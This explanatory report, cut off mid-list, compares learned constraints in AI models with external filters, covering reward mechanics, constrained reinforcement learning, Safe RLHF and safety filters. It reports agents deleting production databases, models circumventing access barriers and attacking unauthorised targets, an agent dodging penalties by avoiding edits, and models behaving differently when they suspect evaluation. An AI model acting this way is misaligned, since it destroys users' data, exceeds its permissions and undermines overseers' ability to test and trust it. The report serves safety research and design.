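# Whether AI models can learn lasting constraints from costly consequences, compared with external filters

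## What it means for a model to learn a constraint

A constraint is a limit on what an AI model does that should hold even when crossing it would help with the task. Developers can train a model to respect the limit without an outside system enforcing it, which makes it a learned constraint. They can also leave the model unchanged and add an external filter, which is a classifier, rule or permission check that blocks or alters inputs, outputs or actions. Most large developers do both, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) calls defence-in-depth. It is still an open question whether costly consequences can teach a model a constraint that people can rely on. The question became a practical one when companies began giving models access to their files and servers.

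An agent is a model equipped with software tools that let it act as well as write. An agent with access to a company's database might be asked to move the customer records into a new format by the end of the day. Several thousand old records do not fit. Repairing them would take hours, but deleting them would take one command, and the job would then be marked successful. A constraint against destroying data has to hold in this situation, when deletion would help the agent finish its task.

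AI agents have already deleted production databases. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The PocketOS case looks more like a mistake than a deliberate shortcut, since the agent had misread a routine task. An agent with a firm limit on deletion would still have stopped to check. But the case gives little evidence about what an agent does when it correctly works out that deleting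 data would serve its goal.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The result, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model, has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

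Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the output they want, such as transcripts in which an agent asks before it deletes anything, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar output more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no example outputs, the model tries actions, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In RL from human feedback, the score reflects people's preferences. Raters judge a sample of outputs, and a second model usually learns to predict their ratings so that it can score many more outputs than people could read.

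This training produces a policy, a rule stored in the weights that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If training cuts the chance of the database shortcut from one in five to one in a thousand, an agent that faces the same choice ten thousand times will still delete the records about ten times.

### Three routes for a consequence

Suppose the agent deletes the records and the company loses a week of orders. This outcome can reach a model as a training signal that changes its weights, as text in the context of its current task, or as a note that software stores for later.

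The training signal is the easiest of these to misunderstand, because the word "reward" suggests something that the model receives. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) explains that the model first acts through a batch of episodes, and a reward function then scores the actions. Gradient descent, the procedure that works out which way to nudge each weight, then changes the model so that the good actions will be more likely in the next batch. The score is never an input to the model during this process. Ringer compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. Turner (2022), whose *Reward is not the optimization target* Ringer is restating, suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Engineers can also include the score as text in the model's context, but this has different effects.

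A model can therefore leave training less likely to delete records but with no memory of the deletion that caused the change. Training reduces the lost orders to a number, uses that number to adjust many weights slightly, and starts the next episode with no memories. A database administrator who once wiped the wrong table can remember the mistake and consider whether a new situation resembles it. The trained model may have only the altered tendency, and how widely that tendency applies depends on what the update changed.

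Text in the context, such as an error message, a furious reply from a customer or a standing instruction, does not change the model's weights. The model can quote the text and reason from it during a session, but loses access to it when the session ends.

A stored note lasts longer because the software can load it into later sessions. Many agents have a memory tool, so after the loss the agent or its supervisor can write down what happened. People can read, correct or delete the note. It has no effect unless the software retrieves it, and even then it is only more text in the context, which the model may or may not follow.

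### A penalty, a lesson and a reason

One of the usual remedies for the agent with the database is a penalty, an amount that developers subtract from the reward when the training software records an unwanted action. Repeated penalties would make the agent less likely to use the delete command in situations like those where it was penalised. OpenAI trained against a closely related behaviour, but with a bonus instead of a penalty. Its Codex models, which write software, tended to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that during RL a simulated user kept making conflicting edits, and the model received positive reinforcement if it left them in place.

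A penalty depends on what the software records, and a model can avoid the record in more than one way. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) recounts a case from Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, where the reward function penalised unwanted edits. The model asked more clarifying questions and made far fewer edits, because it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. This account is second-hand, but the same reasoning applies to the database. An agent that learns to ask endless questions about the old records no longer deletes them, but it doesn't do its job either.

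A stored lesson ("deleting unconverted records lost us a week of orders; ask first") would give the agent a reason for caution to read, but would not change its underlying tendencies. Such text can still help considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of its models on realistic office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a text that tells the agent when to stop and get approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. The newer GPT-6 Astra's overall rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, and it took no destructive actions in either condition. Astra's restraint therefore depended much less on the text than Sol's did. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

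Written instructions do not guarantee that a model will comply. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent ran a destructive or irreversible command, although its instructions prohibited this unless someone explicitly asked for it.

Explaining the reason for a constraint is meant to cover more than one command. Developers can train the model on documents that explain why records matter, who depends on them and what happens if they are lost, in the hope that the model will treat an unfamiliar way of destroying data as the same sort of act. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes training documents that each go through seven fixed headings, including "Key constraints" and "Possible consequences", before reaching the "Best feasible path" and a verification. The model can thus learn about a consequence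 from a written description, without receiving a score or having caused the consequence itself.

A model can understand the reason for a rule without being bound by it. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The card's interpretability analyses, which look at activity inside the network, indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". If that reading is right, a better explanation of the rule would not have been enough to prevent them.

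### Filters outside the model

An external filter leaves all of this unchanged and acts on what passes between the model and the world. A prompt filter checks the input before the model reads it, and a response filter checks the output before the user sees it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical of production systems. For agents, a filter can also inspect each tool call before it runs. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) explains that such mechanisms constrain the model from outside "rather than assuming the model will remain safe on its own".

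In the database example, the natural filter is a permission check. The company gives the agent an account that can read and update records but cannot delete them, or it requires a person to confirm every deletion. Neither measure changes the agent's policy, so the agent may still try the command, but the command fails.

PocketOS had no such barrier. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), Jer Crane of PocketOS put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. The hosting company Railway let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. OpenAI gave a similar account of a run of file deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* (2026) reports that these almost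 always happened when the model accidentally cleared a variable that points to the user's home folder while in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) nor the automatic reviewer switched on. The remedies OpenAI named, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), were an updated developer message, safer permission modes and additional safeguards in the surrounding software, none of which changes the model's weights.

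A response filter cannot inspect what happens inside the model, and it may receive the output only after a malicious instruction has taken effect. A filter that checks commands one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent without permission to delete a record might overwrite every field in it with blanks, and a filter that looks only for deletions would allow each update.

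### Four tests of a learned constraint

An agent may leave the old records alone because the database blocked the command, because the case resembled a training example, or because the task looked like a test. Good behaviour alone does not show which explanation is correct. To help distinguish a learned constraint from these other causes, researchers can test whether the behaviour persists when the filter is removed, in unfamiliar situations, after further training, and when a violation would benefit the agent and seems unobserved.

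Removing the filter is the simplest of these to arrange. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable declines a task only because of those safeguards, the refusal isn't evidence that the model has learned a constraint. For the same reason, OpenAI runs many of its safety evaluations without the released product's safeguards.

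Unfamiliar situations are harder, because training rewards behaviour and many different rules can produce the same behaviour. Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards. Similarly, an agent penalised only for deleting tables labelled "production" may have learned to avoid the label. *Lattice* (2026) accepts that trained constraints can perform strongly within the training distribution, but that leaves open how they perform outside it. One way to find out is to build the test after training, as OpenAI did with workplace tasks in which the agent runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked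 for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Astra did much better but still failed in nearly one run in five, though mostly with low stakes.

Further training matters because developers often continue to fine-tune models after release. A customer may also fine-tune the database agent on a thousand transcripts of fast, successful migrations in which deletion never comes up. Those transcripts wouldn't contradict the agent's earlier caution about deletion, but training on them could still weaken it. *Harness as an Asset* (2026), which proposes moving constraints out of the model and into code, says that a weight "can drift or be overridden by fine-tuning; a Python assertion cannot". An assertion is a line of code that halts the program when a condition fails. People can edit the code too, but their edits leave a visible trace.

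The most important situation to test is one where a violation would benefit the model and seems unobserved, but it is also the hardest to stage. OpenAI took the most difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in offensive security, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no authority to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra never did, although OpenAI had built no training environments to target this test. However, a model may suspect a trap. In separate tests of Astra by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls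 the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Nobody can safely test directly for a catastrophic violation, so confidence has to come from behaviour in safer settings, which the model may recognise as tests. For example, a company can give its agent a copy of a database to see what it deletes, but the agent may notice that it is a copy.

### Two starting intuitions

One reasonable intuition is that limits learned from experience should generalise to cases that rules don't cover. No list of forbidden commands covers every way to ruin a database, but an agent that has learned how harmful data loss is should recognise a new way. OpenAI's system card for Astra expresses this hope: "a well-aligned model should just know that certain actions are inappropriate", even when nothing blocks them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly calls the model's own alignment the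 "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a model's restraint may still depend heavily on written rules. The institute put Astra through simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet establish how much that affected its actions.

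The second intuition is that people should not rely on a limit they cannot inspect. An engineer can read a permission check line by line and establish which commands it stops. Nobody can yet read a model's policy from its weights this way, and Carlsmith counts the opacity of AI cognition among the problems that make safe generalisation hard to confirm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes violations that are "provably impossible" from those that are "merely unlikely". A trained policy on its own can only make violations unlikely. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times (0.063% of tasks), against 73 for its predecessor. That rate is low, but a company with one irreplaceable database may reasonably want it to be zero.

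The argument from inspection applies much more strongly to some filters than to others. According to the same work on robotics-inspired guardrails, designers seldom know exactly where the boundary of safe behaviour lies, and guardrails for language models rely on learned approximations, such as classifiers that estimate risk. Such a classifier is itself a trained model, and its limits are no easier to read from its weights than those of the agent it guards.

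## Penalties and filters in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to let harmful outcomes shape a model's behaviour. The training software can subtract a penalty from the reward after the harm occurs, or a filter can run throughout training and replace each dangerous action before it takes effect. Much of the research on both methods uses simulated robots, because researchers can define a collision exactly and count every one. Harm from a language model is harder to define and count, but developers use the same mathematics to train against it.

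### What a negative score changes

A policy gradient is a rule for changing a model's weights so that actions with good scores become more likely. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward the policy earns, and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. A(s, a) is the action's score, usually measured against the average for the same situation, and E means an average over the actions the model actually tried. A positive score moves the weights in the direction of ∇ log π(a | s), and a negative score moves them the opposite way.

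The update uses only a single number, A, from the outcome. Suppose the database agent has a 20% probability of deleting the old records, a 50% probability of overwriting them with blanks, and a 30% probability of repairing them. It deletes them and receives a score of −1. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each action, a single large update (a step size of 1) cuts the probability of deletion to about 7%. The probability of overwriting rises to 62%, while the probability of repair rises only to 31%. Nearly all the probability lost by deletion goes to overwriting, which the agent already favoured and which destroys the data just as thoroughly.

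The score contains no information about the lost orders or what the agent should have done instead. Later penalties can correct the overwriting, but only after the agent has tried it and the software has recorded the harm. In a large network, one update also affects related actions, because they share weights. Caution about deleting records could therefore spread usefully to overwriting them, or unhelpfully to clearing out temporary files. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens. As deletions become rare, so do the penalties that discourage them, and the agent may forget what it learned.

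### A budget for harm

Researchers usually formalise the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, recorded separately from the reward, and a budget d. If J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost, the aim is to

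maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Later rewards and costs often count for slightly less than immediate ones. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the same definition to text. The situation is everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the costs correspond to harmful language.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the main argument for keeping cost and reward separate. A designer who combines them has to choose how heavily to penalise harm relative to useful work, and cannot calculate beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A separate limit on cost lets the designer specify the acceptable level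 of harm directly.

They also conjecture that a cost function will transfer between tasks better than a reward function. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. This is a reason to expect the cost function itself to carry over, but a policy trained with it in one factory may still fail in the next.

Critics object that somebody still has to specify the cost, so a mistake there would move the problem to the cost function instead of solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can come from human judgements, as reward functions already do.

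To train under a budget, most methods convert it into an adjustable price, using what mathematicians call the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm updates the policy to increase L, and between those updates it also adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. While costs exceed the budget, λ rises and harmful actions score worse. When costs fall below the budget, λ falls again. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that read images as well as text, updates the logarithm of λ instead, so that the price always stays positive. It estimates the current cost from a moving average of recent outputs.

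### The price of a shortcut

Suppose the database shortcut earns a reward of 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6, but the shortcut destroys something valuable in 20% of cases. If training subtracts a fixed penalty λ each time this happens, the shortcut's average score is 1.0 − 0.2λ, so training favors honest work only if λ exceeds 2.

If the software records the loss in only 10% of cases, the shortcut's average score becomes 1.0 − 0.1λ, and λ has to exceed 4. A developer who believed the software caught every loss might set the penalty at 3, thinking that was enough. The shortcut would then average 0.7, and the best policy would always take it. Imperfect detection like this is a serious problem with language models.

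The necessary penalty also depends on the shortcut's reward. If that reward were 3.0 instead of 1.0, λ would have to exceed 12 even with perfect recording. A constraint should hold however large the gain from violating it, but a penalty discourages a violation only if it outweighs the gain. The trained agent may not make this comparison itself, but nothing in the objective favours a firm limit over such a trade-off.

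If a budget of d = 0.05 replaces the fixed penalty, an agent that takes the shortcut with probability p has an expected cost of 0.2p and stays within budget as long as p is at most 0.25. At p = 0.25 it earns an average of 0.7 per task, compared with 0.6 for honest work every time. The best policy under the constraint therefore takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. Over a thousand tasks, that means 250 shortcuts and about 50 losses, all of which the constraint permits because it limits only the average cost.

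While λ is below 2, the best response is to take the shortcut every time, which puts the cost at 0.2, over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2, the best response is never to take it, so the cost drops to zero and λ falls. λ therefore hovers around 2, where both options score the same, and the agent's behaviour can swing with it. If the software misses half the losses, the measured cost is only 0.1p, and the best policy takes the shortcut half the time. The true cost is then 0.10, twice the budget, even though the measured cost meets it.

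In theory, a budget of zero would exclude the shortcut. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats a zero budget as a limiting case of the constrained decision process, and notes that ordinary budgets can still permit rare but catastrophic failures. When the budget d is zero, λ can never fall, so any recorded violation raises the penalty permanently. However, a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so some chance of a violation remains, and violations that nobody records still incur no penalty.

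In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) prove that when the task rewards exceeding a limit, a penalty that grows with the square of the violation leaves some violation at any finite weight. This is because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit. For example, a car's task reward might peak at 10 metres per second, and fall with the square of the difference from that speed, on a road with a limit of 8. If the penalty has nine times the weight of the task, the best speed is 8.2. At ninety-nine times the weight, it is 8.02.

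Ray and colleagues list other budgets that come closer to a prohibition: limits on the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, limits on the average cost of the worst outcomes, and separate limits for each situation. A company that will tolerate one lost database in a million tasks could set that limit as a probability, but it would need an enormous number of trials to check that the agent complied.

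### Safety Gym

The standard early comparison of these methods used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released it on 21 November 2019 and described it in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. It has 18 main environments, each with a task reward and separate safety costs. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

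Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's reward, its costs, and the average cost over the whole of training. The average matters because an agent that learns by trial and error in the real world does damage while it learns. They tested two ordinary RL algorithms, versions of both with an adaptive λ (the Lagrangian methods), and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update. They included the ordinary algorithms to show that an agent can do well at the task without being safe. They were surprised that CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

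These results and the algorithms they cover are now old. A successor, *Safety Gymnasium*, added tasks with several agents, tasks in which the agent works only from images, and a library of 16 algorithms. But researchers still use the basic approach, and have since applied it to language models and to robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

### Safe RLHF for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the adaptive penalty to RL from human feedback. The paper starts from a problem with the ratings. When someone asks a model how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. A rater who has to pick one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against harm, and the training data doesn't record how they did so.

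Dai and colleagues asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. One model learned to predict the helpfulness rankings and supplied the reward. A second learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels and supplied the cost, which was above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. The algorithm then trained the language model to earn more reward while λ, the weight on the cost, rose or fell with the average cost.

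The original goal was for every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every response a model could give, so the constraint applies to the average cost instead. Since harmless answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine refusals at −1 and one dangerous answer at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a threshold of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each response separately, and counts one as safe only if its cost is zero or less.

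In the experiments, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, went through three rounds of this training. Human evaluators found the resulting model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) also reports that, after Safe RLHF, the distribution of costs shifted downwards for the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harm. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings because the costs came from a learned cost model, the kind of model the training had optimised against.

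From the second round onwards, researchers attacked the partly trained model and added the successful prompts to the next round's training data. These attacks exposed weaknesses that the original prompts had not covered, so what the model learned in the first round worked on familiar requests but did not fully generalise to others. People had to find these weaknesses before further training could correct them.

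Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average constraint, and replaces that constraint with a high-confidence one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so the penalty acts as an external control and the model learns nothing from it.

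### SafeVLA for robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. SafeVLA trains such a model under several cost budgets at once. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), besides the training itself, the method includes defining what counts as unsafe, deliberately provoking unsafe behaviour, converting it into costs, and evaluating the robot in multiple scenarios. Provoking the behaviour matters because a policy gradient can only penalise what the robot does.

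The resulting robot has no separate mechanism that stops it at a boundary. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA and similar methods for this. They improve safety, but the robot's behavior still depends on the probabilities in its policy, and nothing enforces a physical limit while it moves. *VLSA* proposes adding a constraint layer that needs no training.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) builds safety into training without constantly trading reward against cost. It learns to estimate from images which situations are still safe for the robot to operate in. Training pursues the task reward within this safe region and favours recovery near its edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this lowered cumulative safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

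Much of the cost that remained under SafeVLA was evidently avoidable without making the robot more timid. However, both figures are relative, so they don't measure how often either robot does something dangerous, and a 57% cut still leaves 43% of the cost.

### Training behind a filter

Safety filters are common in robotics. Oh and colleagues proved that using one during training need not hold the agent back, although many researchers had believed it would.

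The proof relies on a safe set, which contains every situation from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car speeding towards a wall has left the safe set once it can no longer brake in time, even though it has not hit anything yet. A perfect filter lets through every action that keeps the agent inside this set and replaces every other action with one that does. Letting safe actions through is as important as stopping dangerous ones, because an overcautious filter could rule out the best way of doing the task.

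The agent then trains as if the filter were part of the world. It proposes an action, the filter passes or replaces it, and the agent receives the reward for whatever was actually executed. The proof establishes three things about this arrangement:

- The agent never fails during training, whatever RL algorithm it uses, because every executed action keeps it in the safe set.
- An algorithm that would converge on an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards also converges here, because the filtered world is itself such a process.
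- A policy that is optimal behind the filter earns as much, when it runs through the same filter, as the best policy that never fails.

The last result holds because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones, so every safe action can take effect and no unsafe one can. Maximising over all proposals is therefore the same as maximising over safe actions only. This standard sets the probability of failure at zero, whereas the shortcut example had a budget of 0.05.

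The proof has demanding conditions. The filter must be perfect, every training episode must start inside the safe set, and the environment and reward rule must not change over time. The algorithm must also explore enough to converge, and the same filter must stay in place at deployment.

Engineers can rarely build a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that computing one exactly does not scale beyond about six continuous variables, and the observations in their tests had 40 or 72. They therefore trained one neural network to estimate whether a situation was safe and another to take over in an emergency, and built two filters from them. The simpler filter relied on the estimate. The stricter one simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of emergency control, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a stop, which is known to be safe.

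They tested both filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, with five training runs per method. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. The stricter filter allowed no violations during training. The simpler one allowed some, because its estimates were imperfect, but fewer than CPO or an unconstrained algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On the circling task, the stricter filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

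These results support the proof in a favourable setting, where the walls do not move, a stationary car is safe, and a simulator can predict outcomes. A filter for the database agent would have to recognise every sequence of commands that ends in an unrecoverable loss, and once half the records have been moved, it would have no safe state to fall back on, as the car does when it is stationary.

### Adding the filter late

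Some developers will train an agent without a filter and add one when they release it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game. Each robot tried to reach its opponent's line first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. One group of policies trained and played behind a learned filter. Four others trained with a violation penalty, an adaptive multiplier, CPO, or episodes that ended at a violation. The researchers tested these four both without a filter and with the same filter added after training.

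In the symmetric version of the game, the late filter raised the safe rate of the policy trained with an adaptive multiplier from 69.1% to 91.5%, slightly above the 90.0% for policies that had trained behind the filter. That policy's win rate rose only from 37.2% to 44.6%, compared with 76.5% for the filter-trained policies. In a second version, where one robot attacked and the other defended, the late filter lowered the win rate of three of the four methods, including a drop from 68.1% to 46.0% for the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them.

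Even the policies trained behind the filter committed a violation in about one game in ten. A high safety score can also conceal a useless agent. In the hardware trials against a human opponent, the robot trained with CPO committed no violations in ten rounds as a defender, but it only wandered passively across the field and never held off the attacker.

### What the policy learns behind the filter

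In the shortcut example, a perfect filter would replace every attempted shortcut with honest work, so the agent would earn 0.6 whatever it proposed. Both proposals would score the average, so A would be zero for both and the policy gradient would not favour either. An agent that proposed the shortcut 90% of the time at the start of training could still do so at the end. It would be optimal by the standard of the proof, and it would never have caused a loss. If someone switched off the filter, it would start causing losses in 18% of its tasks.

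This is why the guarantee does not cover the policy itself. The proof concerns the filtered actions, and many different policies can lead to the same ones. The filter also prevents the consequences that could have taught the agent to avoid the shortcut. Cao and Borrelli conclude that an agent trained this way must keep its filter when deployed.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of removing the filter. They trained a simulated quadcopter to follow a figure-eight course that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it perfectly meant violating the limits. Some controllers trained without a filter, either with a fixed penalty for each violation or with no penalty. Others trained with a filter and lost reward each time it corrected an action, in proportion to the square of the difference between the proposed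 and executed actions. The table gives their average returns, out of a possible 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
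| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The controllers with small correction penalties did well with the filter, but without it their returns were only 11 and 31, which means they could no longer follow the course. They had come to rely on the filter for part of the flying as well as for safety. With a correction penalty of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but returns varied much more between runs without it.

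The violation penalties show the tuning problem that Ray and colleagues described. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 made violations more common during training, and with penalties above 1, the controller failed to learn the task. Even at the best setting, the quadcopter was outside its limits for two-thirds of its training.

Penalising corrections has two advantages over penalising losses, and both appear in the shortcut example. The filter has already removed the extra 0.4 that the shortcut would have earned, so in theory any penalty above zero makes honest work the better proposal. The agent is also penalised for every attempt, not only for the one in five that would have ended in a loss. A penalty on losses alone would have to exceed 2. The quadcopter needed a much larger correction penalty than we would expect from this reasoning, probably because its filter was also helping it to fly.

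Even so, every controller broke the limits once the filter was removed. Stronger correction penalties reduced violations but never eliminated them, whereas there were none during evaluation with the filter in place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even after this kind of training. For the database agent, the equivalent would be a permission check that blocks each deletion and reports the attempt to the training software. That could teach the agent some real reluctance, but only about the commands the check recognises.

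Cao and Borrelli went further towards a policy that works without its filter. They trained a simulated racing car to imitate an expert driver, using supervised learning rather than rewards. After each imitation step, they adjusted the policy to bring its actions closer to the nearest ones a filter would certify as safe. When tested without a filter, the car broke the limits in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 15.3% after ordinary imitation, and lap times were almost identical. The best version that combined imitation with a weighted safety penalty broke them in 5.8%. Safe examples alone were not enough, since a car trained to copy an expert who drove behind a filter still broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes.

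Most of the improvement seems to have come indirectly, through the training data. The filter had something to correct in only 6% to 7.5% of the situations that training checked, and most of the resulting change in the car's behaviour was in situations that needed no correction. A car that drives more safely early in training visits different parts of the track, and the expert's advice about those places is added to its training data. When Cao and Borrelli trained a new car by ordinary imitation on data collected this way, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for a new car trained on data from ordinary imitation. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the situations in the training data, and they still recommend a filter as a fallback on the track.

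## How learned caution fades, and attempts to build in fear

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops producing new examples of it. If training continues without those examples, the agent can forget the lesson. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) found that some agents keep repeating the same fatal mistake for as long as they keep learning. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them.

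### Why the lesson disappears

Lipton and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), an older type of reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that discounts later rewards. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

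Suppose a robot falls off a ledge 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and then learns to stay away. If the buffer holds only the latest 10,000 steps, every fall has left it by step 20,000. Keeping every experience only slows the problem. After a million steps, falls make up 0.01% of the data, and only about one in 300 training batches of 32 experiences contains a fall.

This would do no harm if the agent kept its estimates in a table, because the entry for the ledge would stay the same. In a network with shared weights, training on safe ground also shifts the estimates for the ledge. Researchers call any such loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, whether or not it involves a disaster. Once the estimates for the ledge drift high enough, the robot walks off it again.

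A larger penalty does not solve this. It lowers the target for each recorded fall only while that fall is still in the training data. After that, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

This kind of forgetting requires further training, so a model whose weights stay fixed after release keeps whatever caution it had. Lipton and colleagues did not test the policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models. But those methods usually discard each batch of experience after a few updates, so they have even less protection against losing old examples.

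### A second network that predicts danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a separate network to recognise situations that come shortly before a disaster. It works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in disaster, the software copies the last few situations before it into a danger buffer. The number it copies is the fear radius. Earlier situations from the episode go into a safe buffer.
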